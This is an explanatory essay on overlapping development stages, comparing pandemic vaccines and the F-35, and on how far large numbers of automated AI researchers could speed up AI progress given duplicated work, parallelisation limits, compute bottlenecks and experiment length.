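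Even so, a pandemic easily justifies this. allAfrica's *Nigeria: CEPI Launches Global Plan* (2026) cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average, or nearly $60 billion a month. Avoiding 1% of that loss for two months would pay for the fifth line. The same article reports modellers' estimate that having vaccines within 100 days of identifying the virus could have saved more than eight million lives. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about eight months after that 100-day mark, which works out to roughly a million lives for each month of delay.

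Overlap accounts for only part of the time saved, because the ten-year timeline includes exploratory research that had largely been done by 2020. The leading vaccines were built on platforms, methods that can carry different targets, so developers could adapt an existing design to the new virus. It is hard to say how much time this earlier research saved and how much came from overlapping the stages. A programme that overlapped its stages but had no suitable platform for its disease would probably save much less.

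### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Its supporters want to finish much of the slow work before an outbreak. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies, plans to study most of the virus families that could cause a pandemic and to place vaccine platforms with regional manufacturers in advance. This is also work at risk, because most of the prototype vaccines may never be needed.

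Progress is mixed. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* described global readiness as increasingly fragile. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reports the Secretariat's view that the goal is not possible in many regions. According to GloPID-R, a network of research funders, the Secretariat, which monitors the mission, is due to close in March 2027.

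Funding is also uncertain. Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that CEPI wants $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031 and has $1.1 billion of it. In September, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom, about a tenth of the remainder. In 2025 the US government cancelled more than $700 million in funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, and CEPI replaced $54.3 million of it.

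An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is now testing the idea. It is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which has no licensed vaccine. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by 13 September 2026. These figures come from the country's 122nd situation report, so if the reports are daily, the 100 days have already passed.

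CEPI has responded by backing five vaccine candidates that use different technologies. Its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) announced up to $16.5 million for the fifth, from the Egyptian company Minapharm. Minapharm's platform is similar to the technology behind a licensed vaccine against smallpox and mpox. That technology has also produced long-lasting immunity in a vaccine against a related Ebola virus. In late August, the Bundibugyo version still had to complete preclinical work before its first human trial. A familiar platform shortens the early research, but researchers must still wait for evidence about the new vaccine.

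### The F-35

The F-35, a US fighter aircraft, began with a competition in the 1990s for which two companies built full-scale prototypes of rival designs, as Scherer recounts. The trouble came after one design had won, when production overlapped with testing for well over a decade.

GAO warned about the overlap from the beginning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not the Right JSF Answer* describes an early report in which GAO objected that production would begin with almost all of a seven-year flight test programme still to come. It recommended slowing production so that testing could catch up, but the Department of Defense disagreed.

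The department had planned to decide in 2019 whether the F-35 was ready for full-rate production. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023), it had still not finished the required tests in May 2023 because of simulator delays, but the manufacturer was already building more than 125 aircraft a year. A year earlier, GAO had calculated that the department was on course to buy about a third of its planned F-35s before making that decision, and pointed out that fixing aircraft after production costs more than solving the problem first. Defense One (2022) reported that hundreds of jets would need expensive new systems that would not be ready until at least 2029.

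Sometimes the overlap did not even save time. In 2024 the department was sending newly built jets straight into storage because testers had not yet approved an upgrade to their hardware and software. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed the delay to the attempt to develop, test and operate the aircraft all at once.

The programme's total acquisition cost is now $89.5 billion above its 2012 estimate, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). That increase includes growth from causes other than overlapping stages. For example, GAO attributes part of an earlier $13.4 billion increase to the decision to spread purchases over more years.

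The two programmes differ in every term of the decision rule. Saving a month was worth far more in the pandemic, when people were dying for lack of a vaccine, than for a jet that would spend that month in storage. The F-35 was also much less likely to avoid changes. A company fixed its vaccine's composition before the large trials, which then showed whether that product worked. The F-35's designers kept changing the aircraft, so a jet built early was almost certain to need alterations.

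The losses also had different limits. If a vaccine failed, its maker could throw away the doses and lose only what they had cost. A fighter with an outdated computer is kept, so the Air Force has to pay for repairs on every jet already built. At 125 aircraft a year, each year of delay in testing adds another 125 jets that may need repairs. Buying fewer jets until the tests were complete, as GAO recommended, would have limited that number even if the testing had run just as late.

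## How much could parallel experiments speed up AI research as a whole?

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which would let them add researchers by running more copies of a program. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI systems matched human experts at today's running costs. The leading AI companies now employ thousands. Nobody knows how much faster progress would be with millions of researchers. For a 900-fold increase in research labour, simple growth models allow progress to be more than 200 times faster, while AI researchers who considered a similar case guessed 2 to 20 times faster.

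### Duplicated work

Economists usually assume that N times as many researchers make progress N^λ times as fast. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working at the same time partly repeat each other's work. A 900-fold increase in researchers makes progress 30 times faster if λ is 0.5 and about 230 times faster if λ is 0.8.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the full model behind this assumption:

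growth rate of technology = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The two exponents are difficult to separate, because if the number of researchers doubles and growth barely changes, the cause could be either duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if researchers working in parallel helped each other and never duplicated work. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that past data identify only ratios of such parameters, so the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone.

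That ratio matters because better software would also provide more automated researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the simplest version, the number of automated researchers is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β) and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

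With Chan and colleagues' figures, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. If more duplicated work lowered λ to 0.5 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, reaching that pace would take about 44 months. In this model, duplicated work can delay an acceleration by years, but it doesn't prevent one.

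### A ceiling on useful work

The formula N^λ has no upper limit. With a λ of 0.5, 2.8 billion times as many researchers would complete a year's progress in ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to go through several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

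Trammell's model in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* adds "parallelisation technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, this technology or the research inputs. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, its tools could keep 100,000 usefully busy, and λ is 0.5. Expanding to 900,000 researchers would make progress 10 times faster instead of 30, because those beyond the first 100,000 would add nothing until the tools improved.

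Research can also improve the tools, so the ceiling can rise. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How fast parallelisation technology improves | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as in the standard model |
| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research inputs | Progress still accelerates, but less quickly |
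| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

We cannot tell from past growth rates which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them. If he is right, the ceiling has had little effect on the data.

The serial depth of experiments partly explains the limit on this speedup. Extra computers can run more experiments side by side, but each experiment contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. A company couldn't avoid this sequence by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

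The other source is coordination. A million AI researchers would need to pursue different plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of a model also share its biases. He thinks quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Automation could therefore raise the ceiling a long way in one step without removing it.

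*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more gradual limit, in which a growing workforce does the most easily divided tasks first, so λ falls as the workforce expands. For example, if λ were 0.7 for the first 30-fold increase in researchers and 0.3 for the next 30-fold increase, the combined 900-fold increase would make progress 30 times faster, compared with 117 times faster if λ stayed at 0.7.

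To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination software raises that number. A larger group may also use up the easy improvements sooner, which would look like duplication. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same result would reduce this problem. The experiments in which ten teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 are a small-scale start, but they are far from showing what happens with millions of agents.

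### Scarce computing power

Even perfectly coordinated researchers need computers for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this limit with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

pace of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power and L is research labour, both relative to today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and computing power stays at today's level, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, however much labour is added. The table shows the resulting speed-ups.

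| ρ | 900 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used a value of −0.4, from US manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop software progress from accelerating.

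Forethought considers such estimates a weak guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to machinery varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a separate survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. ρ also tends to be closer to zero over longer periods, because firms find ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and AI researchers might make that adjustment in weeks.

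A more specific objection is that research needs experiments rather than computing power itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The gain is smaller if useful experiments must grow with the largest models, for example if they always need at least 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. Forethought replies that the number of these near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power, but progress has not slowed. This reply is not decisive, because companies with growing budgets may each have kept running as many as before.

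The formula is also hard to reconcile with the past. Between 2012 and 2025, computing power for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. If neither could easily replace the other, a shortage of labour should by now have made extra computers almost useless, but companies still want more of them. Defenders can answer by counting near-frontier experiments instead of computing power, since their number has changed far less. The strength of the bottleneck therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

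Forethought rejects the usual economic estimates, and its best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, but it still puts the chance of an extreme software-driven acceleration at 10–40%. It defines this as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

There is little direct evidence on ρ in AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that an attempt to estimate it from changes in relative prices was inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could estimate it by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

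### The slow corporation

Another way to judge the value of extra labour is to imagine less of it. One thought experiment compares a normal AI company with a slow one that has the same total computing power. The slow company has a fifth as many staff, none of them better than the normal company's median researcher, and only a week for every year the normal company has. Supporters of the argument guess that the normal company could match the slow company's progress in at most a tenth of its own time.

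They then imagine an automated company with 50 times as many workers as the normal one, all as good as the best human researchers and thinking 50 times as fast. They argue that if the normal company progresses ten times faster than the slow one, the automated company should progress at least ten times faster than the normal one. Otherwise, it would be a remarkable coincidence that today's companies are close to the point where more and better labour stops helping. Their best guess is that the automated company would progress about 20 times faster than the normal one.

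Critics point out that the slow company would fail partly because its methods were designed for other conditions. A week is too short for a frontier training run as companies now organise them, and the slow company would have far more computers per researcher than it knew how to use. If the whole field had developed under the slow company's conditions, it would probably have made training runs more parallel and automated more of the experimental work. This would reduce the slow company's handicap, but it is hard to guess by how much, so the comparison cannot give a reliable number.

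Duplication is another problem, since 1,000 automated research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. Supporters can reply that even with a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to a fivefold increase, and the workers would still think 50 times faster. But their experiments would not run 50 times faster, so a three-month training run would feel to them like a wait of more than 12 years.

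### How long experiments take

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar scenario. In it, 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, and running the copies doesn't reduce the amount available for experiments.

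The interviewees estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Even a 20-fold speed-up is less than the 30-fold speed-up that faster thinking alone would bring if researchers did nothing but think. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already queuing for computers.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what these answers imply. Suppose everything except the waiting became 30 times faster. An overall speed-up of 2 would mean that unavoidable waiting now takes up 48% of a project's time, while a speed-up of 20 would mean less than 2%. The interviewees may have had other limits in mind too, so these percentages only illustrate how much the answer depends on waiting.

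The interviewers spoke in March 2024 with people they already knew, who stressed how uncertain they were. The interviewees expected small experiments to speed up most, because writing the code usually takes longer than running it. Some of that speedup has probably happened since. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

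The longest waits are for large training runs, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Emberson and Edelman, whom they cite, predict in the title of a July 2025 analysis that frontier training runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027. But if every generation of models needs a new three-month run that builds on the last, a company can train at most four generations a year. Adding processors shortens a run only until the batch reaches its critical size.

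This limit conflicts with the growth model described above. In that model, once progress is ten times faster than today, software quality doubles about every two weeks, or roughly six times during a single three-month run. That is possible only if most improvements don't need a new full-length run. Developers can improve an existing model with further training, and more efficient methods can reach a given level of ability in less time. But a company competing to have the best model may use those methods to train a better model instead of shortening the run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these slow processes would hold back progress.

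### How much research needs large runs

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. It is unclear from this estimate how many of those experiments were large and slow.

Small experiments can miss methods that work only in large models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier, which compounds over three years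 to 3.4 and nearly 16. A company that tested ideas only on small models would undervalue many of the best ones and might reject some.

Researchers already predict some properties of large models by extrapolating from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest there would be no software-driven intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they do not know whether experiments must grow that way.

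### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill, called experimental research taste, on eight AI research tasks. The AI model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 processor. *TasteVal* compares the model's performance with the best human attempt at each task. The human attempts came from 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent.

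The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert attempt takes 20 processor hours to reach some result and a model takes 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match the expert's 40-hour result. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

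Each run uses one processor and does one experiment at a time, so the multiplier measures time saved on a sequence of experiments, which makes it directly relevant to serial depth. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that this time saving does not convert into a saving in processors, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

Better taste does not necessarily lead to much better final results. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration. Most of the stronger submissions combined or adapted published methods, and none of the 540 that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component. So the models have become much quicker at finding good solutions of a familiar kind. This saves experiments but may not be enough to keep progress accelerating.

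The tasks are also easier to learn from than frontier research. Scoring is quick and accurate, and no experiment needs more than one processor. In real research, people often have to work out how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

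Extra thinking can replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%. The model often predicted numerical results and specified when it would abandon an experiment. The confidence interval included zero improvement, but this kind of exchange would let plentiful AI labour make up for scarce computing power.

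Better research taste can eliminate unnecessary training runs, but it can't make the necessary ones finish sooner. If a project would otherwise require ten three-month runs in sequence, a researcher who can rule out half of them in advance saves 15 months, but the remaining five still take 15 months.

### Estimates of an acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that algorithms have recently improved about as fast as research effort has grown, so the acceleration would sustain itself only if a 0.065-point gain made research at least 1% more productive, or about 15% for each full point.

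An estimate based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them puts the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it would have to be, though it seems to be getting stronger. Both percentages are rough. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes. If so, the return on effort is lower and the threshold is higher than 15%.

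Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities, consider what would happen after full automation. They use estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three areas of AI research, which would be enough for progress to accelerate, but the uncertainty ranges for two of the three extend well below 1. Their forecast that the pace would increase tenfold within about 17 months also assumes that no other bottleneck appears, and they describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. They cite Trammell's paper in acknowledging that such models may fail with extremely large amounts of labour.

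In Tadepalli's model, which does not assume full automation, AI systems have to take over more kinds of research tasks and become cheaper to run, and the slower of these two trends sets the pace. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves; existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model includes the computing power needed to run the AI researchers, but not what they would need for experiments and for training new models. Including those limits could only make sustained acceleration less likely.
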